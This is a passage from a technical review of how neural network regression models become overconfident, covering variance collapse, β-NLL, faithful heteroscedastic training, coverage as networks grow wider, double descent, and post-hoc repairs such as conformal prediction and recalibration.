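where $\theta$ holds the weights of the mean network and $\phi$ those of the precision network. The setting $\rho$ determines how much fitting the data counts relative to the penalties, and $\gamma$ determines how much of the penalty falls on the mean. Both lie between 0 and 1. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units at 22 values of each setting, six times per combination. The data were simulated curves with 64 training points and four datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use for comparisons. The results fell into five regimes:

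| Penalties | Predicted mean | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on both | Flat | Flat |
| Weaker, mostly on the mean | Flat | Follows the variation that the mean misses |
| Very weak | Passes through nearly every target | Nearly zero |
| Weak, almost all on the mean | Smooth | Matches each training error |
| Between these extremes | Follows the main pattern | Follows real changes in the noise |

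The boundaries between some regimes were sharp, and near them, networks with identical penalties but different random starting points could overfit in one run and underfit in another. The boundaries lay at different settings for different datasets, but their shapes and order stayed the same. The preprint of the conference paper, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), reports consistent regimes for networks with only one or two hidden layers on a concrete-strength dataset.

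Overconfidence arises in two of the regimes. In one, the mean passes through every target and the variance collapses. In the other, the standard deviation matches each training error, and the intervals cover too few new outcomes even if the predicted mean is exactly right. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the reported standard deviation for each house equals the size of its training error. Houses that happened to sell close to their expected price get intervals that are far too narrow, and the wide intervals of other houses don't make up for it. Nominal 90% intervals then cover only about 65% of second sales.

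### Poor predictions explained as noise

In the flat-mean regime, the penalties make the network treat a real pattern as noise. Seitzer and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary training can cause this without any penalty. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

The cause is again the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted mean, which is the error divided by the variance. Suppose that a model's prediction is off by 5,000 euros for a flat and by 100,000 for a villa, and that training has already matched each reported standard deviation to the error. In thousands of euros, the slope is 5/25 = 0.2 for the flat and 100/10,000 = 0.01 for the villa. The villa's slope is 20 times smaller even though its error is 20 times as large. Training therefore mostly improves predictions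 that are already good, and the villa's large variance persists.

Stirn and colleagues reproduced this on 500 simulated points, nearly all in one range of the input, with one isolated point on either side. A network that learned only the mean fitted both isolated points. A network trained with the ordinary NLL was badly wrong at one of them. Its reported variance there rose quickly, and its prediction never recovered.

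This failure produces wide intervals that are not necessarily underconfident. If the reported standard deviation matches the actual error, the intervals can have the right coverage, and the problem is that the predictions are poor. A mean-variance network can therefore end up with intervals that are nearly zero width or needlessly wide, depending partly on whether the error or the variance adjusts first.

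Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, called *β-NLL*, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own variance:

$$\sigma^{2\beta}\left(\frac{\log\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Training treats the factor $\sigma^{2\beta}$ as a fixed weight, so the network can't lower its loss by changing it. The pull on the mean becomes the error divided by $\sigma^{2-2\beta}$:

| Loss | Pull of the flat | Pull of the villa |
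|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL (β = 0) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β = 1, the same pull as the squared error | 5 | 100 |

They recommend β = 0.5 as a compromise between accurate means and a good likelihood. But the reweighting does not prevent the variance from collapsing. At zero error, the slope of the loss with respect to the variance is $s^{\beta-1}/2$, which is positive for every β, so training keeps shrinking the variance. Setting β = 1 only stops this slope from growing as the variance shrinks.

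Stirn and colleagues propose a way to learn the variance without changing how the mean is trained. Their network has shared layers that feed two outputs, one for the mean and one for the variance. They multiply the loss gradient for the mean by the variance, which turns it into the gradient of the squared error, and they stop the variance output from altering the shared layers. They prove that the mean then receives the same updates as in a network without a variance output, and they call such a network "faithful".

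They compared the methods on 11 UCI datasets. The faithful method matched the best mean predictions on all 11, β-NLL on seven with β = 0.5 and six with β = 1, and the ordinary NLL on only one. On a dataset about yachts, the typical error was 0.66 standard deviations of the targets for the ordinary NLL and 0.02 for the faithful method.

A better-fitted mean can make overconfidence worse, because the network learns the variance from the training errors, which are then smaller. On Boston house prices, the average log-likelihood on held-out data (the NLL with its sign reversed) was −2.0 with the ordinary NLL and −17.4 with the faithful method. A score of −17.4 implies that the errors, measured in reported standard deviations, had a root mean square above five, though a few extreme cases may account for most of it. A fixed standard deviation of 1 would have scored −0.97. On the white wine dataset,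 the faithful method did much better, scoring −1.2 against −22.6 for the ordinary NLL. It protects the fit of the mean, but neither of its two changes prevents the variance from approaching zero.

Jordahn and colleagues also object that if the variance output can't influence the shared layers, those layers may discard information needed only to predict the variance. In their example, one input determines the mean and another determines the noise level, so shared layers trained only to predict the mean don't need to keep information about the second input.

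They also doubt that the failure Seitzer and colleagues described is common. In their experiments, networks with the ordinary NLL predicted about as accurately as the others when training continued until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the NLL on held-out data was lowest. Variance collapse can raise that NLL while the mean is still improving, so stopping there leaves the mean undertrained. This may explain some of the poor mean predictions in earlier comparisons, but not the isolated point in the simulation, where the error persisted throughout training.

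### How well the penalties work

Testing every combination of $N$ values of $\rho$ and $N$ values of $\gamma$ requires training $N^2$ networks. Wong-Toi and colleagues observed that the line $\rho=1-\gamma$ always crosses the good regime, so searching along it requires only $N$. The line runs from strong penalties, mostly on the mean, to weak penalties, mostly on the precision.

The 2024 paper compared the result with β-NLL at β = 0.5. It also included *split conformal prediction*, which trains a network on half the data and uses its errors on the other half to set a single interval width for all inputs. The paper scored the reported noise by the average squared difference between the reported standard deviation and the absolute error on test data. The targets had a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of about 1.

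| Dataset | Mean squared error, line search | Noise score, line search | Noise score, β-NLL | Noise score, held-out width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine (simulated) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Concrete | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Housing | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Power | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Yacht | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.33 | 0.01 |
| ClimSim (solar flux) | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

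The line search had a better (lower) noise score than β-NLL on every dataset except Sine. The largest test was ClimSim, a collection of climate simulations with about 10 million training examples and 124 inputs. The line search also had a lower mean squared error on ClimSim, 0.29 against 0.38.

But on Sine, Power and Yacht, the two columns for the line search are almost identical. The columns match when the reported standard deviation is close to zero, because the noise score then reduces to the squared error. They could also match if the standard deviation were about 1.6 times too large, but the calibration errors, between 0.22 and 0.30, are too high for that. On Sine the calibration error was 0.25, the average absolute gap when all the intervals have zero width. The line search therefore most likely chose collapsed networks on these three datasets.

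The way they chose the penalties probably explains this. They looked for the settings with the lowest errors on the training data, where a collapsed network looks perfect because its errors and its predicted noise are both zero. They also trained for up to 500,000 passes through the smaller UCI datasets, far longer than most practitioners would, which gives the variance more time to collapse.

The noise score is itself biased. If a network reports the same standard deviation for all inputs and its errors are Gaussian, the score is lowest when that standard deviation is about 80% of the true value. Nominal 90% intervals would then cover only 81% of targets.

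An ensemble of six networks without penalties had a lower calibration error than the line search on three of the four UCI datasets, and on Power it did better on every measure. On Concrete, however, its noise score was about 130,000, so some of its predicted standard deviations were hundreds of times larger than the spread of the targets. Unpenalised training constrains the variance tightly at the training points but leaves it almost free elsewhere, so it can be enormous at new inputs. The calibration error barely reflected this problem. According to the 2023 preprint, the lowest calibration errors in the search often belonged to networks with flat means and flat variances. These networks are calibrated but useless, like the network that always predicts the citywide distribution of prices.

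The intervals with a held-out width matched or beat the line search on the noise score for all six datasets. Their means were worse on Concrete, Power and Yacht, where the network had only half the data to learn from. The method gives every input the same width, whether it is easy or hard to predict, but it sets that width from held-out errors, which the network was not trained to reduce.

### Using the same data twice

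Nix and Weigend, who introduced mean-variance networks, argued in 1994 that the variance should be learned from data that was not used to fit the mean. According to Jordahn and colleagues, Nix and Weigend first trained the mean of a shallow network, then froze it and trained the variance on held-out data, and finally trained both together. Jordahn and colleagues revived the second step for deep networks in 2026.

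The averaged loss above gives the argument for learning the variance from held-out data. On prices not used to fit the mean, the squared error includes both the noise and the mistakes in the predicted price, so the best variance covers both. On the training prices, it includes only what the fit has left over. On this view, overconfidence comes from reusing the training data, and greater capacity only makes the problem visible. A small model leaves nearly all the noise in its training errors, so the reuse does little harm, while a network that interpolates leaves none. Quantile regression also reuses its training data, and its 90% quantiles cover fewer than 90% of new targets.

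A supporter of the overfitting account can reply that the training errors are too small because the mean has overfitted by fitting the noise, and that one that had not could safely share its data with the variance. The regime map supports this reply because it includes a region where both outputs learn from the same data without collapsing. Held-out data also does not protect against a variance output that is too flexible. In the example with 65% coverage, the mean was exactly right, so the errors were pure noise. The variance failed because it fitted each error individually, and it would do the same with held-out errors.

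However, preventing the mean from fitting the noise can make its predictions worse. In the medical imaging study, stopping training early enough to keep the reported variance right would have made the predictions less accurate. Jordahn and colleagues similarly question penalising the mean, since a penalty could lose the gains from double descent.

Each account explains part of the mechanism. In networks that are overconfident about the accuracy of the predicted mean, the variance collapses only if the mean fits the noise closely and the variance is learned from the same targets. The overfitting account recommends changing the mean. The noise-level account recommends learning the variance from different data, which leaves the predictions unchanged but leaves fewer examples for training.

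## Whether overconfidence grows with network size

The overfitting account implies that larger networks should be more overconfident. The score plotted by Hamilton and colleagues doesn't establish this, since it also rises when intervals are too wide. Bai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They followed their theory of linear models with an experiment on neural networks that measured coverage directly.

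### Coverage at widths of 64 and 512

Bai and colleagues trained models to predict the 90% quantile on six datasets. Three come from medical expenditure surveys (MEPS), and the others cover crime rates in communities, student achievement in Tennessee (Star) and bike rentals. On each dataset they compared a linear model with three networks that have two hidden layers. One network has 64 units in each hidden layer and another has 512. The third also has 512, but training changes only its last layer and leaves the others at their starting values. Every model had 1,500 passes through the training data. The table gives the percentage of test targets below the predicted quantile, averaged over eight random seeds:

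| Dataset | Training examples | Examples per input feature | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 1,599 | 16 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Star | 1,728 | 44 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| MEPS 21 | 12,524 | 90 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |
| MEPS 19 | 12,628 | 91 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| MEPS 20 | 14,032 | 101 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
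| Bike | 8,708 | 484 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |

The wider of the two fully trained networks had lower coverage than the narrower one on all six datasets. On Community the difference was 13 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 3 points. At nominal levels of 80% and 95%, the wider network had lower coverage in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Bike at the 80% level, where the two networks' coverage differed by 0.6 points.

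An upper quantile can also cover too little because a network's predictions are consistently too low, even if its intervals have the right width. This is unlikely to have happened on all six datasets, but Bai and colleagues did not train the lower quantiles that would rule it out.

Having many weights does not by itself make a network overconfident. On Community, both wide networks have about 315,000 weights, or 197 per training example. Coverage is 63.1% in the network where training adjusts all the weights and 87.9% in the partly frozen network, where it adjusts only 513.

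The frozen network's coverage is almost as high as the linear model's, although it has five times as many trainable weights. For 512 features and 1,599 examples, the formula for linear quantile regression gives coverage of only 77%. The 512 features are functions of the same 100 inputs, so they probably overlap and act like fewer features. Training may also have ended before the frozen network fitted the targets as closely as it could. Bai and colleagues report only test coverage, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart without the training loss.

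The amount of data affects coverage as much as the width does. At both widths, coverage across the six datasets rises with the number of examples per input feature, from Community with 16 to Bike with 484. One reason may be that an example with many close neighbours is harder to fit individually, because the network's output has to change sharply to reproduce its noise and not theirs.

The number of weights per example is a worse guide to coverage. The wide network has similar numbers of weights per example on Bike (31) and MEPS 21 (27), but it covers 87.7% on Bike and 73.1% on MEPS 21. On Community, the narrow network covers only 76.5%, even though it has fewer than 7 weights per example. Examples per feature don't fully explain coverage either, because MEPS 19 and MEPS 21 are almost the same size and their coverage at width 512 differs by more than five points.

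None of these networks seems to have interpolated its training data. If one had, its upper quantiles would all cover about half of new targets, whatever the nominal level. On Community, the wide network, with 197 weights per example, covered 56%, 63% and 74% at nominal levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. The experiment therefore shows only how coverage changes as networks approach interpolation.

### Later sweeps

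Wu and Politis varied width in finer steps, using simulated data for which they knew the true distribution of the targets. They used six formulas with five inputs and three kinds of noise, and for each drew 500 training sets of 2,000 examples and 500 of 10,000. Their networks had two hidden layers of 10 to 50 units.

The benchmark is a Gaussian interval built from two networks, one that estimates the expected target and one that estimates the expected square of the target. The variance is the second estimate minus the square of the first. For all six formulas and both sample sizes, coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points lower at width 50 than at width 10. The decline improved calibration in two of the twelve cases, both for the same formula, where coverage fell from 96.6% to 95.0% with 2,000 examples and from 96.3% to 94.5% with 10,000.

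They also tested a method of their own, in which each of 200 networks estimates the probability that the target lies below one point on a grid. The interval then runs between two grid points with at least 95% estimated probability between them. The table shows the results for the first formula, whose noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, so a perfect interval has a length of 3.92:

| Units per layer | Gaussian interval, 2,000 examples | Gaussian interval, 10,000 examples | Grid method, 2,000 examples |
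|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.6% (length 4.27) | 91.8% (4.16) | 95.1% (4.66) |
| 30 | 89.9% (4.12) | 91.6% (3.98) | 96.2% (5.56) |
| 50 | 88.7% (4.15) | 90.8% (3.99) | 96.8% (5.95) |

The Gaussian intervals were longer on average than perfect ones but still covered too few targets. Correctly centred intervals that were all 4.15 long would have covered 96% of targets, so the shortfall must come from wrong centres and from widths that vary too much between inputs. This supports the estimation-error account more than the idea that wide networks underestimate the noise. The true shortfall may be somewhat larger, because Wu and Politis left out test points where the estimated variance was negative.

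With the grid method, the same increase in network width made the intervals too wide. Whether overconfidence grows with network size therefore depends on how the intervals are built. An unsigned calibration error would have risen for both methods, without showing that they erred in opposite directions.

The largest networks in this study have about 2,900 weights each, which is small by current standards. Wu and Politis suggested that the intervals would improve again if the networks kept growing, but they did not test this because of the extra memory and running time.

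Evidence on large pretrained models is weaker. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) compared classical methods with graph networks and sequence models at predicting molecular properties. It scored the regression tasks for accuracy and checked calibration only for classification, where the classical methods did better. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) tested seven frontier language models on four molecular regression datasets. It examined whether their stated uncertainty ranks predictions correctly by error, but not whether that uncertainty has the right size. A model can rank its errors perfectly while every interval is half as wide as it should be. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger language models were better calibrated, but that result does not concern regression intervals.

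### How prediction error falls again after interpolation

The hope that larger networks will recover rests on double descent, in which test error peaks and then falls again as models grow. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) illustrates it with polynomials fitted to 20 points from a sine curve. At a degree of about 20, the interpolation threshold, the polynomial has just enough coefficients to pass through every point. Essentially only one curve does so, and it may swing wildly between the points. At much higher degrees, many curves fit all the points, and choosing the one with the smallest coefficients gives a smoother curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains the peak in the same way: a model that can only just fit the sample is extremely sensitive to its noise.

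The least-squares example with 1,000 house sales shows how large the effect is. Beyond 1,000 parameters, suppose that the fit always uses the smallest weights that reproduce all the prices. For independent normal features, the noise in the prices then adds

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}$$

to the expected squared error on a new house, where $n$ is the number of sales, $p$ the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With 1,100 parameters this is about ten times the noise variance, with 2,000 it equals the noise variance, and with 11,000 it is a tenth of it. A second source of error works against the improvement. With more features than houses, the data cannot determine every weight, so the fit misses part of the true pattern.

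Whether the total error falls as the model grows depends on the model. *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) studied models that grow by adding random combinations of the same inputs, and proved that both sources of error shrink as the model grows past interpolation. *Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and Gretton, 2021) analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer, random first-layer weights and a little noise added to the inputs. These networks can interpolate and still predict nearly as well as possible, but in theory their error rises again once the number of parameters grows faster than the square of the number of examples.

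The shape of the curve also depends on the loss. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) compared four models of the time until an event and attributed their different double-descent behaviour to how each loss approaches its lower limit. According to the same paper, nobody has established when double descent must occur, even for ordinary regression. It is also unknown whether the second minimum is lower than the first.

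### Whether intervals recover too

Better predictions do not necessarily bring better intervals. In the house example, intervals based on the training errors stay at zero width once the model fits the training data exactly, and the fitted quantiles of linear quantile regression stay at about 50% coverage, however good the predictions become.

Intervals based on the true noise level behave differently: their coverage falls as the test error rises and recovers as the test error falls. Nominal 95% intervals that treat noise as the only source of error in the fitted prices would cover 46% of new sales with 900 parameters, 44% with 1,100, 83% with 2,000 and 94% with 11,000.

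The Gaussian intervals of Wu and Politis might also recover, even though they use only training data. If interpolation changes each network's function only very close to the training points, both networks are roughly right elsewhere, so the difference between the two estimates is close to the true variance. A mean-variance network would not recover in this way, because its loss pushes the variance itself towards zero.

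Theory goes furthest for *random-feature regression*. A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values, much like the frozen network of Bai and colleagues. Its interpolation threshold is easy to locate, since it lies where the number of hidden units equals the number of examples. Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee (2023), in *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression*, studied its Bayesian version, which reports the variance

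$$s^2(x)=\hat\sigma^2\Bigl(1+\tfrac{1}{d}\,h(x)^{\top}\hat\Sigma\,h(x)\Bigr).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector of hidden-unit outputs for input $x$, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $\hat\Sigma$ measures how poorly the data determine the output weights. The noise estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the training error.

The reported variance does not collapse, even though the training error vanishes when the model fits its training data exactly. As the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the uncertainty about the weights grows without limit, and the product of the two approaches a finite value. Baek and colleagues proved that, for very large models and datasets, the average reported variance never falls below the true noise variance.

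With a vanishing penalty, the actual error grows without limit at the interpolation threshold while the reported variance stays finite, so the intervals are far too narrow there. In simulations with finite models, the reported variance also became unstable near the threshold. Beyond the threshold, how the two compare depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If the signal is strong, the best penalty for a very large model is close to zero, and the reported variance is larger than the actual error. In a simulation with 300 examples, 100 inputs and no noise, it was far larger. If the signal is weak and the user chooses the best penalty, the reported variance matches the actual error.

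For these models, overconfidence is worst near interpolation, and much larger models have intervals that are about right or too wide. Baek and colleagues conclude that coverage can be arbitrarily low or high, depending on how the dimensions grow relative to each other. However, the features in these models stay fixed during training, and in the experiment of Bai and colleagues, coverage was 88% or 63% depending on whether the feature layers were trained.

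Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, extended the model to corrupted data. To allow for 5% corrupted targets, the user replaces the 90% interval with a 94.7% interval, which is about 18% wider. In simulations, the researchers added a large error to a share of the training targets. As this share grew, the peak in test error became much higher but stayed where the number of hidden units equals the number of training examples.

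A constant allowance widens the intervals by the same proportion at every model size, so it cannot match an error that rises steeply near the threshold. The proof that the adjusted variance peaks at the same model size as the original variance also assumes that the original has a peak, but Baek and colleagues found no peak as the penalty approaches zero. Caprio and colleagues suggest using held-out data to choose the allowance, which would let it change with model size.

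Clarté and colleagues found that with a weak penalty, the true variance of a linear model's coefficients and the bootstrap estimate of that variance both peak where the number of parameters is close to the number of examples. A stronger penalty lowered the peak.

### Parameter count, training error and test error

Making a network wider usually changes three things at once: the number of weights, how closely the network fits the training targets, and how well it predicts new ones. For an interval based on the training errors, only the last two matter. If errors are Gaussian with mean zero, a nominal 90% interval covers a share

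$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.645\,\frac{\text{training error}}{\text{test error}}\right)-1$$

of new targets, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and both errors are root mean squares. Suppose that a wider network lowers the typical error on new houses from 24,000 to 20,000 euros and the error on the training houses from 18,000 to 12,000. The ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.6 and coverage from 78% to 68%. The wider network is more overconfident although it predicts better.

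A network's fit can change while its number of weights stays fixed. In the experiments of Wong-Toi and colleagues, changing the penalties took networks of one size from flat predictions to complete variance collapse, and in the medical imaging study, longer training made the same network overconfident. Conversely, once networks are large enough to interpolate the training data, their training error is zero at every size, but their test error still changes with size.

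A model with more parameters can even be simpler. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) measures complexity by how the model behaves on new inputs instead of counting its parameters. Plotted against this measure, the two halves of the double-descent curve become two similar U-shaped curves over about the same range. Overconfidence plotted against parameter count can therefore rise, fall or do both across models whose effective complexity hardly differs.

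### An experiment that would settle the question

The cleanest test would use one fixed set of real inputs with simulated targets, so the true noise level is known. With 2,000 training examples, the hidden layers could grow from 4 units to 4,096 in steps of two. The test would use the measured training error rather than the number of weights to find where interpolation begins, because the networks of Bai and colleagues did not interpolate their training data even though they had many more weights than examples.

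At each width, the experimenters would train four groups of networks: one with a constant variance, one with the Gaussian NLL, one with the pinball loss, and one with its spread fixed at the true noise level. For each network they would report training error, test error, average interval width, and the shares of targets above and below the interval. With 20,000 test examples, chance would move the measured coverage of a 90% interval by only about 0.2 percentage points. Coverage varies more than that between training runs, so each setting would need perhaps 20 seeds.

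Networks of each width would also need to be trained in two ways. In the first, all networks would get the same number of passes through the data, as in the experiment of Bai and colleagues. In the second, each network would train until it reached the same training error. If coverage fell with width in the first but stayed level in the second, width would reduce coverage only by making networks fit the training data more closely. If coverage still fell at equal training error, something else about large networks would have to be responsible, most likely a larger test error.

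Giving some networks the true noise level would show how much of the shortfall in coverage comes from wrong predictions alone. If the estimation-error account is right, these networks would also be overconfident, most of all near interpolation, and their coverage would recover if the test error fell again. If the noise-level account is right, coverage should not recover for networks that learn their spread from the training data. The difference in coverage between the two groups at each size would show how much is lost by estimating the spread from the same data used to fit the predictions.

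## Whether intervals can be repaired while the overfitting stays

Changing a network's size changes both its predictions and its intervals, which makes it hard to tell what caused the overconfidence. Researchers can separate the two by keeping a trained network's predictions as they are, overfitting included, and using held-out data to adjust only the intervals. If the adjusted intervals reach their nominal coverage, overfitted predictions do not have to make a network overconfident.

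In one example, least squares fits 900 parameters to 1,000 house sales. Nominal 95% intervals based on the training errors extend about 12,000 euros either side of the prediction and cover 16% of new sales. The typical error on held-out houses is about 63,000 euros, and intervals based on that error extend 124,000 euros either side and cover 95% of new sales. This corrects the coverage without changing the overfitted weights, but the intervals are too wide to be much use to a buyer.

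Repairing the intervals doesn't always show why they were too narrow, because the same adjustment works whether the network underestimated the noise or the intervals left out estimation error.

### One scale factor for the variance

The simplest repair, which Levi and colleagues proposed, multiplies every reported variance by the same number $\gamma$. The user trains the network, freezes it, and chooses the $\gamma$ that gives the lowest NLL on $n$ held-out examples. For a Gaussian distribution, setting the derivative to zero gives

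$$\gamma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\bigl(y_i-\mu(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)},$$

which is the mean squared z-score. If a network reports half the true standard deviation, $\gamma$ is about 4 and the standard deviations double. With normal errors and 200 held-out examples, the corrected standard deviation is typically within about 5% of the right one.

The factor does not change the predictions or the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, so it works well only if the reported variances are too small by roughly the same proportion for every input.

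### Quantile recalibration

The method of Kuleshov and colleagues corrects each quantile level separately:

1. Calculate the PIT of every held-out example.
2. For each level, find the PIT value below which that share of the held-out examples lies.
3. Report the network's old quantile at that PIT value as the new quantile.

For the network that predicts half the true spread, 90% of the PIT values lie below about 0.995, so the old 99.5% quantile becomes the new 90% quantile. Kuleshov and colleagues fitted a rising curve to the PIT values, but counting them gives an equivalent result.

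Unlike a single scaling factor, this method can correct a skewed or heavy-tailed error distribution, but it works poorly when the network's reported variance has collapsed. Once a target lies more than about eight reported standard deviations above the prediction, its PIT rounds to exactly 1 in double precision, which erases the differences between large errors. The reported variances therefore need to be rescaled first.

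### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

*Conformal prediction* builds intervals by ranking held-out errors. In the split version, which sets a single width for all inputs, a user who wants 90% intervals and has 99 held-out houses proceeds as follows:

1. Train the network without these houses.
2. Calculate the absolute error of its prediction for each of them, and sort the 99 errors.
3. Take the 90th smallest error and extend every new interval by that amount either side of the prediction.

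The guarantee comes from symmetry. If the new house comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, however badly the network has overfitted and whatever shape the errors have. In general, with $n$ held-out examples and nominal level $\lambda$, the user takes the error at rank $\lceil (n+1)\lambda\rceil$, and the coverage is

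$$\frac{\lceil (n+1)\lambda\rceil}{n+1},$$

provided that no two errors are equal. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the held-out and new examples carries no information.

This probability also averages over the possible held-out sets. With a particular set of 99 houses, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 1,000 houses by about one. A 99% interval needs at least 99 held-out examples, because with fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of errors and the interval becomes infinite.

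The user can rank other quantities instead of absolute errors. Locally adaptive conformal prediction ranks each error divided by the reported standard deviation, which makes intervals wider where that standard deviation is larger. Conformalized quantile regression ranks the distance by which each target misses its predicted interval, then moves both ends of every interval by the chosen distance. Dheur and Ben Taieb proved that ranking the PIT values gives quantile recalibration if the user divides the counts by $n+1$ instead of $n$. With that change, quantile recalibration has the same guarantee.

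### A variance output fitted on held-out data

Jordahn and colleagues learn a separate variance for each input after training. They train a network on the squared error alone, freeze it, and record the outputs of several of its layers on the held-out examples. For each layer, they predict the variance as a weighted sum of that layer's outputs, passed through the softplus function, and fit the weights by minimising the NLL on the held-out data. The final predictive distribution is the average of the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean but different variances.

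They use the middle layers because the last layer often gave poor variance estimates. The last layer usually still contained the information about the variance, but a weighted sum could not extract it. A small neural network applied to the last layer did as well as the best single layer on 10 of their 13 prediction tasks, although it needed a well-chosen penalty on its weights.

Without a strong penalty, extra flexibility was harmful. On one molecular energy, the average of the simple variance outputs had a test NLL of −3.46, while a small network with access to all the layers and the same penalty setting had a test NLL of 5.64. The small network had probably fitted the noise in the held-out errors.

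### Results on molecules, faces and house prices

Jordahn and colleagues compared this method with mean-variance networks on 13 tasks. Ten use QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules, and predict properties such as energies. The others predict a person's age from a photograph, California house prices, and the release years of songs. They used a graph network for the molecules, an image network for the photographs, and a transformer for the house-price and song data.

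The mean-variance networks used β-NLL, the ordinary NLL, a version of the ordinary NLL with different output parameters, or the faithful method of Stirn and colleagues. Each learned its variance from the training data, and then one scale factor was fitted on held-out data. The comparison also included a network with a single variance for all inputs, which was fitted on the same held-out data.

The table gives the test NLL, for which lower is better, on six of the tasks:

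| Task | Ordinary NLL, before rescaling | Ordinary NLL, after rescaling | One variance for all inputs | Held-out variance outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest occupied orbital energy | 281 | −1.94 | −1.69 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy at 0 K | 28.5 | −2.93 | −2.85 | −3.46 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | −4.49 | −4.81 | −4.15 | −4.97 |
| Age from a photograph | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.43 | 3.25 |
| Californian house prices | 0.679 | 0.546 | 0.663 | 0.519 |
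| Release year of a song | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.60 | 3.36 |

The change in NLL shows roughly how overconfident the networks were. For the orbital energy, the fall from 281 to −1.94 implies that the errors had a root mean square of about 24 reported standard deviations, though a few extreme cases may account for much of this. It was about 7 for the ages and 1.4 for the house prices.

The size of the repair therefore varied greatly. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that the networks for house prices and songs stopped training before they fitted their targets exactly, so the variance did not collapse. That explanation fits both the overfitting and the noise-level accounts, which predict the worst overconfidence where training errors are smallest.

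The collapsed variances still contained useful information. After rescaling, the orbital-energy network beat the network with a single variance (−1.94 against −1.69), so its reported uncertainty must have been related to its actual errors. In many of these networks, the variance had shrunk to almost nothing but still ranked the molecules in roughly the right order.

Fitting the variance entirely on held-out data gave the best NLL on ten of the 13 tasks. β-NLL did better on the other three, which were house prices (0.434 against 0.519), songs (by a small margin) and polarizability, a molecular property on which the held-out method's results varied widely between runs. The methods had similar average prediction errors on most tasks.

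A more flexible repair of the mean-variance networks did not help reliably. The researchers replaced the scale factor with a rising curve that converts each predicted variance into the expected squared error. For house prices, the curve lowered the ordinary network's NLL from 0.546 to 0.415. For ages, with 2,410 held-out photographs, it raised the ordinary network's NLL from 3.37 to 3.86 and the β-NLL network's from 3.32 to 6.57.

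QM9 tests the repair of overfitted networks less directly than the age task does, because its targets contain almost no noise to fit. They come from quantum-chemical calculations, which give practically the same answer each time. A network that reproduces them has therefore not fitted noise, and its errors on new molecules are almost entirely mistakes in the fitted function. The age task does have noise, because a photograph does not determine a person's age exactly. In that task the predicted variance had collapsed, and a correction based on held-out data repaired most of the damage without changing the predicted ages.

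The held-out set was also used to decide when to stop training and, for β-NLL, to choose β, so errors on it were probably slightly smaller than errors on entirely new data. The effect must have been small, because 90% conformal intervals built from the same held-out data covered 89.9% of test targets.

### Repairing large chemistry models

Retraining a very large model to output a variance can take too much compute, which makes repairing its intervals after training attractive. Jordahn and colleagues tested their method on UMA and AllScAIP, two models trained on 100 million examples to predict molecular energies. They used 10,000 new molecules to fit the variance and another 10,000 to test it, and repeated this on three separate samples.

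With a single variance for all molecules, the test NLL was 0.290 for UMA and −0.354 for AllScAIP. The averaged variance outputs lowered these values to −1.36 and −1.94, respectively. Last-layer Bayesian methods improved on the single variance only slightly or not at all.

The intervals were still miscalibrated at some levels. The expected calibration error, another average of the gaps between stated and observed frequencies, fell from 0.209 to 0.133 for UMA and from 0.186 to 0.053 for AllScAIP. If the formula averages absolute gaps over quantile levels, UMA's remaining error is larger than the 0.103 of a network that reports half the true spread. The remaining error may well be underconfidence, since the same method made intervals too wide at most levels on the 13 smaller tasks.

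### Coverage after the repair

Jordahn and colleagues also measured coverage at four nominal levels. The table gives percentages averaged over the 13 tasks, with the average width of the 90% intervals relative to those of split conformal prediction:

| Method | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | Relative width at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL, rescaled | 89.3 | 93.7 | 95.8 | 98.0 | 1.58 |
| β-NLL, rescaled | 88.5 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 1.29 |
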